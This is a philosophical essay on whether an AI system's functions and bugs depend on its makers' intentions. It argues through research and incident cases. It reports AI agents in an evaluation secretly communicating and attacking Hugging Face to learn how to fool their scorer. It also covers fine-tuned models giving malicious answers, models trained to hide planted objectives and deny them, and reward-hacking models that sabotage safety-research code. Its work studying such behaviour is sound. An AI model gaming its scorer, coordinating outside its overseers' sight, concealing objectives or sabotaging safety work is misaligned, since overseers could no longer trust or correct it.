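OpenAI introduced the thumbs-up reward to make answers better, since a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong. A follower of Millikan could say that the training process had a function derived from this intention, and that the flattery it produced had its own function, which conflicted with the first.

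On the deployment account, the verdict depends on whose purposes count. OpenAI did not intend the flattery, and its Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy. A model that praises every business plan also poorly serves someone who asks whether theirs is sound. But when OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users before the release, they seemed to like it. Some of them may have wanted reassurance, and for them the chatbot was performing its function when it flattered them. OpenAI says that many more people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, a use it had not made a primary focus.

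OpenAI explained the model's sycophancy only in terms of rewards and their relative weights, but its explanation of the model's release involves people's decisions. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway because the other tests looked good. Explaining that decision requires some reference to what OpenAI was trying to achieve.

### What the agents were after

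In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation of many AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI trying to find out why.

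METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to carry out the attack mainly to understand how the evaluation's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the evaluation, so they could pass only by fooling the scorer. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds that understanding the scorer was the most common reason in the agents' written reasoning, though some agents were looking for solutions or other resources.

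OpenAI plainly didn't intend the attack, but it is less clear whether training favoured this kind of behaviour. Reinforcement learning that rewards a passing score could favour any means of getting that score, including ones that defeat the purpose of the test. The investigation covered the agents' behaviour around the time of the attack, but not earlier training. According to Greenblatt, OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. The Decoder reports that METR thinks investigators of such incidents should examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. Until someone establishes that for this incident, we can't say with confidence that the attack had a selected function.

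METR's finding involves a different sort of purpose, since the agents had written down what they hoped to learn and how it would help them pass. If the agents can have intentions, the attack had an intended function, gathering information about the scorer, and the intention was the agents' own. This is a problem for the requirement that a function come from the designers' intentions. A defender could reply that the function derives from OpenAI's intentions, because OpenAI gave the agents the goal of passing the evaluation. But if a function can derive from intentions that indirectly, designers' intentions can give a function to behaviour they would have tried hard to prevent, and the requirement no longer excludes much.

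Those who deny that the agents have intentions can still accept most of METR's explanation by treating the written reasoning as a step in the process that produced the attack. The evidence has limits, because METR had about 1,300 very long transcripts and analysed them by relying heavily on AI tools, which it describes as often unreliable.

The investigators read what the agents had written to find out what the agents were trying to achieve. They needed to know OpenAI's intentions only to describe the message board as unsanctioned and the attack as out of bounds.

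### Insecure code and general malice

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code containing a security flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave malicious answers about 20% of the time, whereas the original GPT-4o almost never did. It sometimes suggested violence as a way to make quick cash, or argued for the eradication of humanity. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment, and Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) note in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the team discovered it by accident.

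As a control, the researchers fine-tuned another copy of the model on the same insecure code, but changed the requests to say that the user wanted it for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. That copy didn't become broadly misaligned, so the code alone can't have caused the misalignment.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that rates like the 20% figure depend on the questions, the AI model that judges the answers, and the score at which an answer counts as misaligned. The figure therefore shouldn't be treated as a fixed property of the model. The researchers tested eight models on thirteen datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. Models with nearly the same overall rate could differ a good deal in what they did wrong. Fine-tuning the models on good answers to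 the same prompts had almost no effect.

The effect isn't specific to code either. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced it by training models on bad advice about subjects including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank. The researchers also produced the effect through reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers.

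The training examples gave advice about cars and never mentioned bank robbery, so the model's recommendation to rob a bank can't have affected the loss. On the selected-effects account, the recommendation has no function and must be a by-product, though it is difficult to say of what.

Much as Lindsey and colleagues had done with Claude, Wang and colleagues broke GPT-4o's activity down into features, about 2.1 million of them. They then searched for features that became more active after the harmful fine-tuning. Ten of these strongly controlled misalignment, and the researchers interpret the most effective one as a "toxic persona". Increasing its activity made the original model give malicious answers, and reducing it made the fine-tuned models' answers less malicious.

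This suggests a distinction between the feature's function and its side effects. If fine-tuning made the feature more active because this made bad advice about cars more likely, then training favoured the feature for that effect, which would be its function. Recommending bank robbery would be a side effect, like the sound a heart makes as it pumps blood.

In most of the experiments that Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), misalignment on unrelated questions increased as the loss on the training examples fell. They varied how the size of the updates changed during training, but found no version that learned the narrow task about as well as the others and behaved substantially better elsewhere. They also cite earlier work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that training reaches a general tendency to give bad answers more easily than a tendency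 confined to one subject. If so, training favoured a solution that included misalignment, though it didn't favour misalignment as such.

Li and colleagues reject the idea that the model takes on an evil persona. For each of 822 prompts, they measured the distance between its representation in the original model and the average representation of the training prompts. The closer a prompt was, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and malice was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was close to zero. They averaged the scores over groups of similar prompts, which removes much of the variation, so individual answers are probably harder to predict than the figure suggests.

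They also prompted ordinary models to play an evil character, and distance from the training data then made no difference. In another test, they identified the direction associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code and removed that direction from a model trained on bad medical advice. The second model became more misaligned, which we would not expect if every harmful dataset switched on the same persona. This doesn't refute what Wang and colleagues found when they changed the features in GPT-4o, since those features could help cause misalignment in that model without fully explaining it in every case. Domingues and colleagues describe the question as open, because researchers have tested the rival explanations on different models and data.

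None of these explanations refers to what the people who trained the models wanted. Even the standard for calling an answer misaligned need not depend on what they wanted. Wang and colleagues count an answer as misaligned if it shows malicious intent to harm or control people, or promotes illegal or unethical acts. They exclude answers that OpenAI might merely find undesirable in ChatGPT, such as expressing a desire for more power.

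Intentions do affect the other verdicts. Anyone who deployed the model as an ordinary assistant would say that it was malfunctioning when it recommended robbery. But researchers now produce such models deliberately to study them. If someone repeats the original experiment hoping to get a malicious model, a malicious answer is a success, and the features that produce it have a deployment function. The data, updates and weights could all be the same as when the result was an accident, so on the selected-effects account the malice is still a by-product.

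### A safeguard that didn't last

The effect of the same kind of fine-tuning can also look like the failure of something the original developers put in on purpose. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) compares three versions of a model from the Qwen family: the pretrained model, a version its developers then trained to follow instructions and behave safely, and a version other researchers further fine-tuned on insecure code. Giordani measured the probability each version assigned to a harmful answer in which the model wishes it could kill people who are dangerous to it. Safety training made this answer much less probable, but fine-tuning on insecure code raised its probability back to about the pretrained model's level.

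Giordani concludes that the fine-tuning eroded a safeguard rather than creating something new. This can't be the whole explanation of emergent misalignment, because Wang and colleagues found about as much of it after fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. But with reinforcement learning, the models without safety training became more misaligned than those with it, so the safeguard may give some protection.

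The developers wanted the suppression of harmful answers to last, but the examples of insecure code did nothing to preserve it. Whether its loss is a malfunction depends on how the theory of selected functions treats old selection. Safety training had favoured the suppression, so one could say that the suppression still has its function but can no longer perform it, like a stopped heart. Godfrey-Smith considers only recent selection, so on his view the function may have lapsed, just as the eyes of a cave fish aren't malfunctioning if its ancestors lost their sight over many generations.

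People who want the fine-tuned model to be a safe assistant will call the change a malfunction, and those who wanted a malicious model to study will not. Giordani found the change by comparing probabilities, which he could do without knowing what anybody intended. But he had to know what the safety training was for to call what was lost a *safeguard*.

### Images that fool a classifier

Image classifiers provide an older example of an unintended weakness. Since about 2013, researchers have known that a change too small for people to notice can make a network classify a picture of a panda as a gibbon. Many regarded these altered pictures, called "adversarial examples", as a defect, perhaps caused by too little data.

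In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the networks were picking up something real. They ran an experiment along these lines:

1. Take a picture of a dog and alter it very slightly, so that a trained network classifies it as a cat.
2. Label the altered picture "cat", even though it still looks like a dog.
3. Do the same for a whole set of pictures, and train a new network on them.
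4. Test the new network on ordinary pictures with the correct labels.

The new training set looks full of mistakes to a person, but the network trained on it did far better than chance on ordinary pictures. The network seems to have learned from the faint patterns that the alterations introduced, so similar patterns must also help to distinguish cats from dogs in ordinary pictures.

Others have qualified this conclusion. Preetum Nakkiran replied in the same year that one can construct adversarial examples that contain no useful patterns of this kind, so some of them are bugs after all. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reported that the patterns were of little use to networks that learn from images without labels. Their usefulness may therefore depend on how a network is trained, and not just on what cats and dogs look like.

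If Ilyas and colleagues are even partly right, we have to distinguish the sensitivity to these patterns from the mistakes it causes. Nobody intended either, but training favoured only the sensitivity, because it led to correct labels. As with the frog and the lead pellet, Neander would say that the classifier is working properly when it responds to a faint cat-like pattern, while Millikan would say that it has made an error. It is also an error on the deployment account, because people use the classifier to find out which animal is there.

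The experiment explains the sensitivity without referring to the engineers' aims. But those aims, or at least the aims of the people who chose the labels, explain why "dog" is the right answer for a picture that contains a dog-shaped animal and a faint cat-like pattern.

### Accidents that turn out to be useful

In 1982 the palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba introduced the term "exaptation" for a trait that is useful in a way it didn't evolve for. Feathers, the usual example, probably kept dinosaurs warm or served for display before any animal flew with them. The term also covers by-products that had never been useful before. Gould and Vrba reserved "function" for what selection had shaped a trait to do, and called a newer use an "effect".

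In-context learning may be an exaptation. Suppose someone gives a language model three English words, each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English word. The model will often supply the French for the fourth, although its weights don't change and nobody has told it to translate. OpenAI made this ability widely known in 2020 with GPT-3, which had learned only to predict text. People soon began using examples in prompts to tell models what to do.

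It is unclear how much of this was an accident. Ordinary text contains glossaries, lists and repeated phrases, and a model that picks up the pattern predicts them better. Induction heads presumably formed because copying from earlier in a text lowered the loss. The ability to continue a list of translations may have lowered it as well. If so, training favoured the ability itself, and only its use as a way of giving instructions was new. The heads that began as induction heads and later came to encode a task from examples are a better candidate for an accident.

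The accounts disagree about when the new use became a function. On Cummins's account, the heads had the function as soon as the model had the capacity they contribute to, whether or not anyone had noticed. On the deployment account, they acquired it when people started to rely on prompts with examples. On the ICE account, they acquired it only once someone had good evidence that this method worked and passed it on. On the selected-effects account, users could not give a finished model a new function, because using it did not change its weights. But once developers started to reward models for following the examples in a prompt, training could preserve the ability because of its new use.

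Whether an exaptation can malfunction changes in the same way. An early user who put three translations into a prompt and got nonsense back had no grounds for complaint, because a surprising trick had simply failed to work. Today, a paying customer whose supplier recommends putting examples in the prompt has good reason to say that a model that ignores them is malfunctioning.

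## Finding out what a part does without asking the makers

OpenAI's investigators used what they knew about their company's aims to help trace the goblins. The evidential reading of the designer requirement implies that an outsider without such knowledge can't discover a function. We can test this on systems whose design somebody knows. Investigators work without using the design, then compare their conclusions with it.

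### Three games on an old chip

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran a test of this kind on the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and, with minor changes, in an early Atari games console. Other people had already dissolved the chip's casing in acid, photographed its surface through a microscope, and used the photographs to work out how its 3,510 transistors connect. They had then built a simulation from this wiring that was accurate enough to run real games. Jonas and Kording treated the chip as a brain and three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as its behaviour, and applied the standard methods of neuroscience.

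The researchers knew what a good answer would look like, since computer science students learn it. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns the instruction into signals that switch other parts on and off. Registers hold numbers, and an arithmetic unit adds and subtracts them. The arithmetic unit contains adders built from logic gates, each made of a few transistors.

One method was to damage the chip and see what stopped working. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether the processor could still draw the first frame of each game. The damage stopped none of the three games for 1,565 transistors, all three for 1,560, two for 200, and only one for 186.

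Jonas and Kording think it would be grossly misleading to call one of those 186 a Donkey Kong transistor. The transistor helps to carry out some simple operation, such as addition, that Donkey Kong happens to need at that stage and the other games don't. On Cummins's definition, the transistor does have a causal role in starting Donkey Kong, so the finding isn't false. But it is a poor analysis by his standards, because it assigns a capacity of the whole machine to a single part.

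The other methods had mixed results. Some transistors switched more or less often depending on the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but Jonas and Kording knew from the design that the five they picked as examples had no direct connection with brightness. In a brain, the same result might suggest that the cells process brightness. A search for patterns across all the transistors picked out the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These are real parts of the design, but finding them doesn't explain how the chip computes. Another method looked for regions whose activity predicts later activity elsewhere. It correctly indicated that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps results, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

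This failure counts against using these methods on the first few seconds of three games, but it gives little support to the evidential reading, because it gives little reason to think that only the makers could have explained the chip. Jonas and Kording list some things that would have helped. If they had controlled exactly which code the chip was running, each lesion could have interfered with a single computation. They would also have liked methods that search for hierarchical structure, and they remark that someone who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for them. Only the last of these draws on knowledge of design, and an investigator could learn that general fact about processors from a textbook or a rival company's chip, without knowing what the makers of the 6502 had in mind.

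### Networks with a known program inside

A trained network doesn't usually come with a design for its parts, so researchers have built networks that do. In 2023, David Lindner and colleagues published Tracr, a tool that translates a short program directly into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network used in chatbots. One program reads a series of letters and gives, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that were "x". For c, x, a, it gives 0, 1/2, 1/3. The programmer knows which component detects the x's and which works out the fraction.

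Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, pointed out that these networks are very unlike trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, for example, so a method could do well on them and badly elsewhere. They therefore trained new networks to run the same programs, with each step assigned to a particular component:

1. Swap a component's activation for its activation on another input, as in activation patching.
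2. Make the corresponding change in the program, and penalise the network if its output doesn't change to match.
3. Do the same swap in components that have no assigned step, and penalise the network if its output changes at all.

The last penalty was necessary because without it, the assigned components behaved as planned but others also affected the output. The resulting collection, InterpBench, contains 86 small transformers, nearly all of which run programs of this kind.

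Researchers test a circuit-finding method by using it to rank the connections between components from most to least likely to belong to the circuit. The usual score is the probability that a random connection from the circuit ranks above a random one from outside it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on 16 of the networks. A method that intervenes on connections one by one did better than three of the others and about as well as the fourth, which relies on gradients.

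Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, extended the collection and tested two new methods on 16 networks that they had held back. One method learned from 25 other networks and their answer keys, and its median score was 0.946. The other used no answer keys, only each network and its inputs and outputs. It searched each network separately for connections that would preserve the output when the other connections were replaced, and its median score was 0.950. Tan and colleagues call the results preliminary, but learning from similar designs gave no clear advantage here.

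A method can score 0.95 without separating the designed circuit from many wrong connections. Suppose a network has 262 connections, 18 of them in the circuit, which is about typical of the networks in this test. A method that ranked all 18 at the top, tied with a tenth of the wrong ones, would score 0.95. An investigator who accepted everything at the top would have 42 connections, 24 of them wrong.

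The designers' account of how a network works can also be wrong. Tan and colleagues tried to train networks to run 30 further programs. One program took too long to compile, and 21 of the networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs, which left eight. When Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero instead of swapping them, components outside the intended circuits affected some outputs. The researchers concede that the intended circuits may not be entirely the true ones. In both cases the designers knew how they had intended the network to work, but they had to experiment on it to find out whether it worked that way.

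### From where to what

After finding a circuit, researchers still have to work out what its parts do. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, gave this task to AI agents for 84 of the InterpBench networks, whose circuits have 163 components in total. They told the agents where the circuit was and gave them five examples of inputs and outputs, but no description of what the network was meant to do. For each component, an agent examined the activations, proposed a hypothesis, and wrote and ran code to test it. If the hypothesis failed, the agent could try again, with up to three attempts in all. It then chose one of five labels, such as "indicator" for the component that detects x's, and described the component's role in its own words.

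The best agent chose the right label for 79% of the components. Always choosing the commonest label would have been right for 44%. A different agent did best at working out what the whole network was doing, with 83% correct. Describing the individual components was harder, and the best average was 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, with half marks for a partly correct description. (Two AI models did the marking, and the lower mark counted. Human raters mostly agreed with the marks on a sample.)

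One of the errors is a small version of the problem with the Donkey Kong transistor. The network multiplies each number in a list by the list's length, and the component computes that length. An agent hypothesised that the component transformed each number, and planned to test this by disabling its three most active neurons. This could show that the component mattered, but the result would be the same under almost any account of what it does. Testing did help overall, since when Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, the agent that had identified 83% of the tasks identified only 69%.

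An agent can identify a network's task without understanding its parts. Khan and colleagues also tried a general coding agent on 31 of the networks, without their step-by-step procedure. It identified the tasks equally well, but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases, and in four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network.

Agents may also know the answer already. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that an agent whose explanation of a well-studied circuit matches the published one may have remembered it or made an informed guess. Claude, for example, could guess an algorithm much like the published one for a circuit that tracks entities in a text. Khan and colleagues left out two InterpBench networks because those networks run a famous circuit that the agents had probably read about.

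They also tried the agents on Llama-3-8B, a language model that its developers trained in the ordinary way, in which earlier work had found a circuit for adding three numbers. According to human raters, Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight of the circuit's ten components correctly and the other two partly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written the best descriptions for the InterpBench networks, got only one right and seven wrong, often because it mistook a signal that merely correlated with the answer for a cause of it. Nobody had designed these components, so the raters compared the agents' descriptions with ones that Khan and colleagues had worked out through their own interventions. Unlike the earlier figures, these therefore measure whether two investigations agree.

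### Looking for a planted objective

Researchers can also give a network a known objective, rather than a known circuit, and see whether other people can find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They wanted a model that would try to get high scores from reward models, the networks that rate answers during training, even where those scores were mistaken. They first trained it on documents about errors that reward models supposedly make, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of these errors and to conceal its objective. The model also exploited errors it had encountered only in the documents.

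Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. Three had access to the weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Between them, they looked for interpretable features in the activations, wrote prompts designed to reveal the objective, and searched the training data. The fourth team could only send prompts to the model and did not find the objective.

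The three successes refute the evidential reading if it means that investigators can never find a function without knowing what the designers intended. They are weaker evidence about which kind of access matters, because the only unsuccessful team lacked both the weights and the data. Searching the data was also fairly close to asking the makers, because Marks and colleagues had added documents to plant the objective. The data behind an ordinary unwanted behaviour, however, may not contain any description of it.

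In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the exercise repeatable by replacing the teams with an AI investigator. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training a model on examples of it or on 40,000 documents that described it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, which made 56 models in all. The investigator could chat with a model and, in most runs, use one further tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

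The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. This tool removed the chat format and had the model continue ordinary text from many different openings written by another AI model. Tools for examining or changing the model's activations did less well. On models trained on documents, with the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Where that training was stronger, they made the investigator slightly worse.

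One of the planted behaviours was to give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treat everyone else normally. When an investigator could only chat with the model, it rarely discovered this behaviour. With another tool, the investigator had the model write the *user's* side of a conversation, and the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then tested how the model treated such people and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. An investigator can therefore learn something about a model's training data from the finished model alone.

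At other times the investigator had good evidence but couldn't interpret it. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers to particular tests. Its active features included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about coding and puzzles. Asking the model about itself wasn't reliable either. When Sheshadri and colleagues altered the activations to make models more honest, the models often reported faults they didn't have, and the success rate fell to 22.3%.

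### A dessert that nobody sells

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes an audit that examined the mechanism more closely. The researchers planted three objectives in each of two models: to promote a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse, to argue for Ptolemy's epicycles, and to speak favourably of the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They took a model's activations, subtracted whatever a catalogue of features from other models could account for, and searched the remainder for new features. The passages that activated the top features most strongly mentioned the objective explicitly, as in "Consider Lunaria Mousse".

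When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the rate at which the models expressed their objectives fell from 100% to zero. Suppressing them only while the model read the prompt had no such effect, even at four times the strength, so the features seem to act while the model is writing. This is good evidence that they help cause the behaviour. But the researchers found the features by comparing conversations that showed an objective with conversations that didn't, so to use this method an outsider would first need some idea of when the model misbehaves.

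Suppose an outsider has found the Lunaria Mousse features and the training examples that produced them. The outsider would know what the features contribute to the model's answers, and that training had favoured promoting the dessert. The dessert doesn't exist, and the researchers only wanted something to look for. But a real advertiser could have used the same examples and produced the same weights, so the outsider might naturally but wrongly conclude that a dessert company had paid for the advertising.

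The auditors in these studies recovered a causal role or a trained tendency. That can be enough to identify a function on the selected-effects account, but not on the deployment account, because these features are there to give researchers a test case, as are those of models that researchers make malicious on purpose. Studying the weights would never show whether the features were for research or for advertising, though a published paper or an invoice from an advertising agency might. The evidential reading is therefore more plausible for what people want a system for than for what its parts do, and even evidence of what people want needn't come from the makers.

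In the InterpBench networks, the makers intended each component to carry out a certain step, trained it to do so, and checked that it did. That step is therefore the component's intended function, its selected function and its causal role, so an investigator who recovers it can't use it to separate the accounts in this way.

### When there is no answer key

Planted objectives may be easier to find than ones a model acquires by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning for a narrow purpose changes only a small, interpretable part of a model's internals, whereas a bad habit that develops gradually over ordinary training might be spread more widely. The method of planting also made a large difference. Averaged over the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, and nobody knows which group is more like a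 future model whose problem wasn't planted. Some accidental behaviour could be easier to find than planted objectives, as with ChatGPT's goblins, which nobody had trained it to hide and which users could see.

An auditor in such a game also starts with some information about the design, because they know there is something to find. With an ordinary model, nobody can say when the search is over. The answer key also lists only what the researchers planted. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove the quirks their models already had, so an auditor could discover a real problem and get no credit for it.

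For most components of most networks, nobody has a correct answer to check an explanation against. Tan and colleagues know of no established way to obtain unique or provably correct circuits for real-world transformers. If Williams and colleagues are right that a network has no single true division into parts, several different answers could be equally good.

Biologists have never had a designer to ask what a part does, and Hu and colleagues give an example of how they find out. When a mouse has to wait before making a movement, activity in a region on each side of its brain predicts the movement. Each side might sustain this activity alone, the two sides might keep independent copies, or they might depend on each other. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the earlier pattern. When they silenced both, the pattern had not returned by the end of the wait.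 So either side can hold the plan, and each can help restore it in the other. As in the work on Claude's rhymes, the experiments were informative because the rival explanations predicted different results.

Agreement between investigations can partly make up for the lack of a known correct answer. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which language models of different sizes, and at different stages of training, used much the same algorithm for a task even when different components carried it out. Individual features are less dependable, because several networks trained to break the same model's activity down into features can produce different ones, although each set as a whole captures much the same information.

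But investigators who use the same method can also make the same mistakes. The simulated 6502 is deterministic, so anyone who repeated the lesion experiment would find the same 186 transistors that each stop only one game when disabled, and could again wrongly conclude that the function of some of them is to run Donkey Kong.

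## When mechanism and training history are enough, and when intent must be cited

The explanatory reading of the designer requirement is that every explanation of an output must cite the designers' intentions. An argument from probability counts against this reading.

### The screening-off argument

Let W be a model's weights, x its complete input, and I whatever its makers intended. Then

P(output | W, x, I) = P(output | W, x).

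In other words, once we know the weights and the input, learning what the makers intended doesn't change the probability of any output. The computer adds and multiplies the numbers it has, and the makers' hopes aren't among them. The same goes for training. Let D be the data and feedback, L the objective, U the update rule, and s the random seed, a number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples. Then

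P(W | D, L, U, s, I) = P(W | D, L, U, s).

Philosophers and statisticians say that W and x "screen off" I from the output.

Developers' intentions can still help us predict behaviour when we know less about the system. Suppose that 90% of developers who want a chatbot to decline medical questions get one that does. Of those who want a chatbot to answer such questions, 20% get one that declines, because their training went wrong. If we know only what a developer wanted, we should put the probability that the chatbot declines at 0.9 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. But if we can calculate from the weights that this chatbot will decline this question with probability 0.97, knowing what its developer wanted doesn't change that probability.

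The argument works only if the input is complete, including any hidden instructions, the results of any tools, and the settings for the random draw among likely words. If something is missing, we might learn something about it from the makers' intentions. The record of training must also be complete, and developers may not have kept one. Kroll (2018) argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* that engineers can make any system reproducible, even one that relies on randomness, and that failing to do so when it matters is malpractice. But the equations hold without perfect reproducibility, as long as any remaining randomness is unrelated to what the makers wanted.

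So we can explain why SmartCredit produced 550, and why training gave it the weights it has, without mentioning anyone's aims. That refutes the explanatory reading as a claim about all explanations of outputs, though such an explanation might not be any use to Lucie. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, accepts that even the most complex network is a "mathematical glass box", since anyone with access can inspect every operation. But he thinks so much detail would hide what the person affected needs to know.

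The argument also doesn't show that intentions are causally irrelevant. The weights and the input screen off the training data too:

P(output | W, x, D) = P(output | W, x).

Training data affect an AI system's outputs through the weights, and designers' intentions affect them through the data. Both can help cause an output even if they make no further difference once the weights are fixed, just as burnt toast can set off a smoke alarm even though the toast makes no further difference once the smoke is in the detector. Anyone who dismissed intentions because they act only through the weights would also have to dismiss selected functions, since those also depend on events before the weights were final.

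An output's probability also doesn't determine whether the output is right. We can calculate exactly what the greenhouse model will output without settling which building's temperature it *should* have given, so the equation is compatible with the constitutive reading.

The right explanation also depends on what the person asking wants to know. Besold and Uckelman require a practical explanation to be relevant to the purpose of the question, to help the hearer act in a more informed way, and to be at least approximately true. A trace of the computation easily meets the last condition but may fail the first two. If a regulator asks why the bank trained SmartCredit to agree with human assessors rather than to predict repayment, the answer can't be found in the weights. The regulator is asking about a choice, and the natural answer is what the bank was trying to achieve.

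### Aims that makers write into the training

Developers' aims usually shape a model indirectly, through their choice of data and rewards. Some developers now also write their aims down and train models on the text. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, a long document about the character and conduct it hopes Claude will have. Anthropic says it trains Claude to predict and understand this document, and uses it to generate and grade other training data.

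The screening-off argument still holds here, because the document and everything derived from it belong to D. If Anthropic's staff had written the same sentences insincerely and used them in the same way, the updates would have been the same. But a good explanation of Claude's behaviour may now have to mention the content of those sentences, which is a description of what Anthropic wants.

Anthropic also gives reasons for many of the requests in the constitution, partly because it worries about how training generalises. Suppose developers trained Claude to always recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic, even when this wouldn't help the person. Anthropic fears that Claude might learn that it is the sort of entity that cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. Anthropic is assuming that the same behaviour can generalise differently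 depending on the reason a model associates with it.

Experimental evidence supports something close to this. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic researchers studied reward hacking, which means getting a reward by a shortcut that defeats the reward's purpose. They gave a pretrained model documents about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks where such cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat and also became misaligned much more broadly, for example by sometimes sabotaging code for safety research. In other runs, the researchers changed one line of the training prompt to say the shortcut was acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time in training, but its broader misalignment was 75–90% lower.

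Permission to cheat didn't stop the model from cheating, but it changed what else the model learned from being rewarded for it. This looks like what happened when Betley's team prevented emergent misalignment by saying that the insecure code was for teaching.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested a related method with supervised fine-tuning. In one experiment, they trained a small model on programming problems where every example answer cheated by returning the exact value that a visible test expected. For some versions of the model, the training prompts included an instruction that asked for such code or said that only the visible test mattered. They then removed the instruction and checked the model's answers against two further tests. The models trained with these instructions cheated less and solved more problems than the model trained without them.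 With two of the four instructions, the model did better than it had before training. Irrelevant instructions, such as one to avoid C#, were much less effective.

The appendix offers a simple model of why this might work. Measure how strongly a model shows a bad trait on a scale from 0 to 100. Let T* be the level in the training answers, T₀ the untrained model's usual level, and Tₛ its level when it is given the instruction. After training with the instruction, the model's level without it should be about

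T₀ + k(T* − Tₛ),

where k measures how far changes learned with the instruction carry over when it is absent. Suppose T* is 80, T₀ is 10 and k is 1. Training without any instruction would raise the trait from 10 to 80. If an instruction already brings the untrained model to 70, training has to add only 10 more, and the model ends up at 20 when the instruction is gone.

This fits what we know about gradient descent, since a model that already assigns high probability to the training answers has little loss left to reduce. It fits the programming experiment less well, because none of the instructions made the untrained model cheat. The formula fits that result only if k was well below 1, which would mean the model learned to cheat mainly when told to. In most of the other settings, instructions that brought out more bad behaviour before training did tend to prevent more of it afterwards.

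Small changes in the wording of a training instruction could greatly change its effect. One of the models learned to agree with users because the users in its training data were always right. Telling it during training to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct reduced its later flattery much more than telling it to "respond" that way.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, applied the method to emergent misalignment. They added a line to the training prompts that described the model as a malicious, evil assistant. Models trained on insecure code with this line still wrote insecure code, but were much less malicious elsewhere. A similar-looking prompt that didn't mention bad behaviour had no such effect. The suggested explanation is that the line accounts for the apparent malice in the examples, so training puts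 less pressure on the model to change as a whole.

In these experiments, Wichers and colleagues asked for code that cheats in order to get a model that doesn't cheat. The wording of the prompt shaped what the model learned, and the researchers' actual aim explains only why they chose that wording. To explain the model's behaviour in this case, we therefore have to cite the stated intention, without assuming that it was the real one.

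It is also unclear how much of the bad behaviour these methods remove and how much they only confine to certain contexts. Tan and colleagues could still bring out broad misalignment by telling a treated model that it writes insecure code, a prompt they had never used in training. *Conditional misalignment*, a paper from April 2026, likewise warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers. If so, the training history may have favoured something like "misbehave when the context suggests it", which no one wanted from the treatment.

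### What makes an output a bug

A written statement of intent can also be a standard, even for a model that was never trained on it. OpenAI accepts that its models don't yet fully follow its Model Spec, and this gap allows us to call some outputs bugs. GPT-4o's flattery went against the Model Spec, so it was a bug by OpenAI's own standard, even if training had favoured it. Someone who knew only the weights and the rewards could predict the flattery but could not show that it was a bug by that standard.

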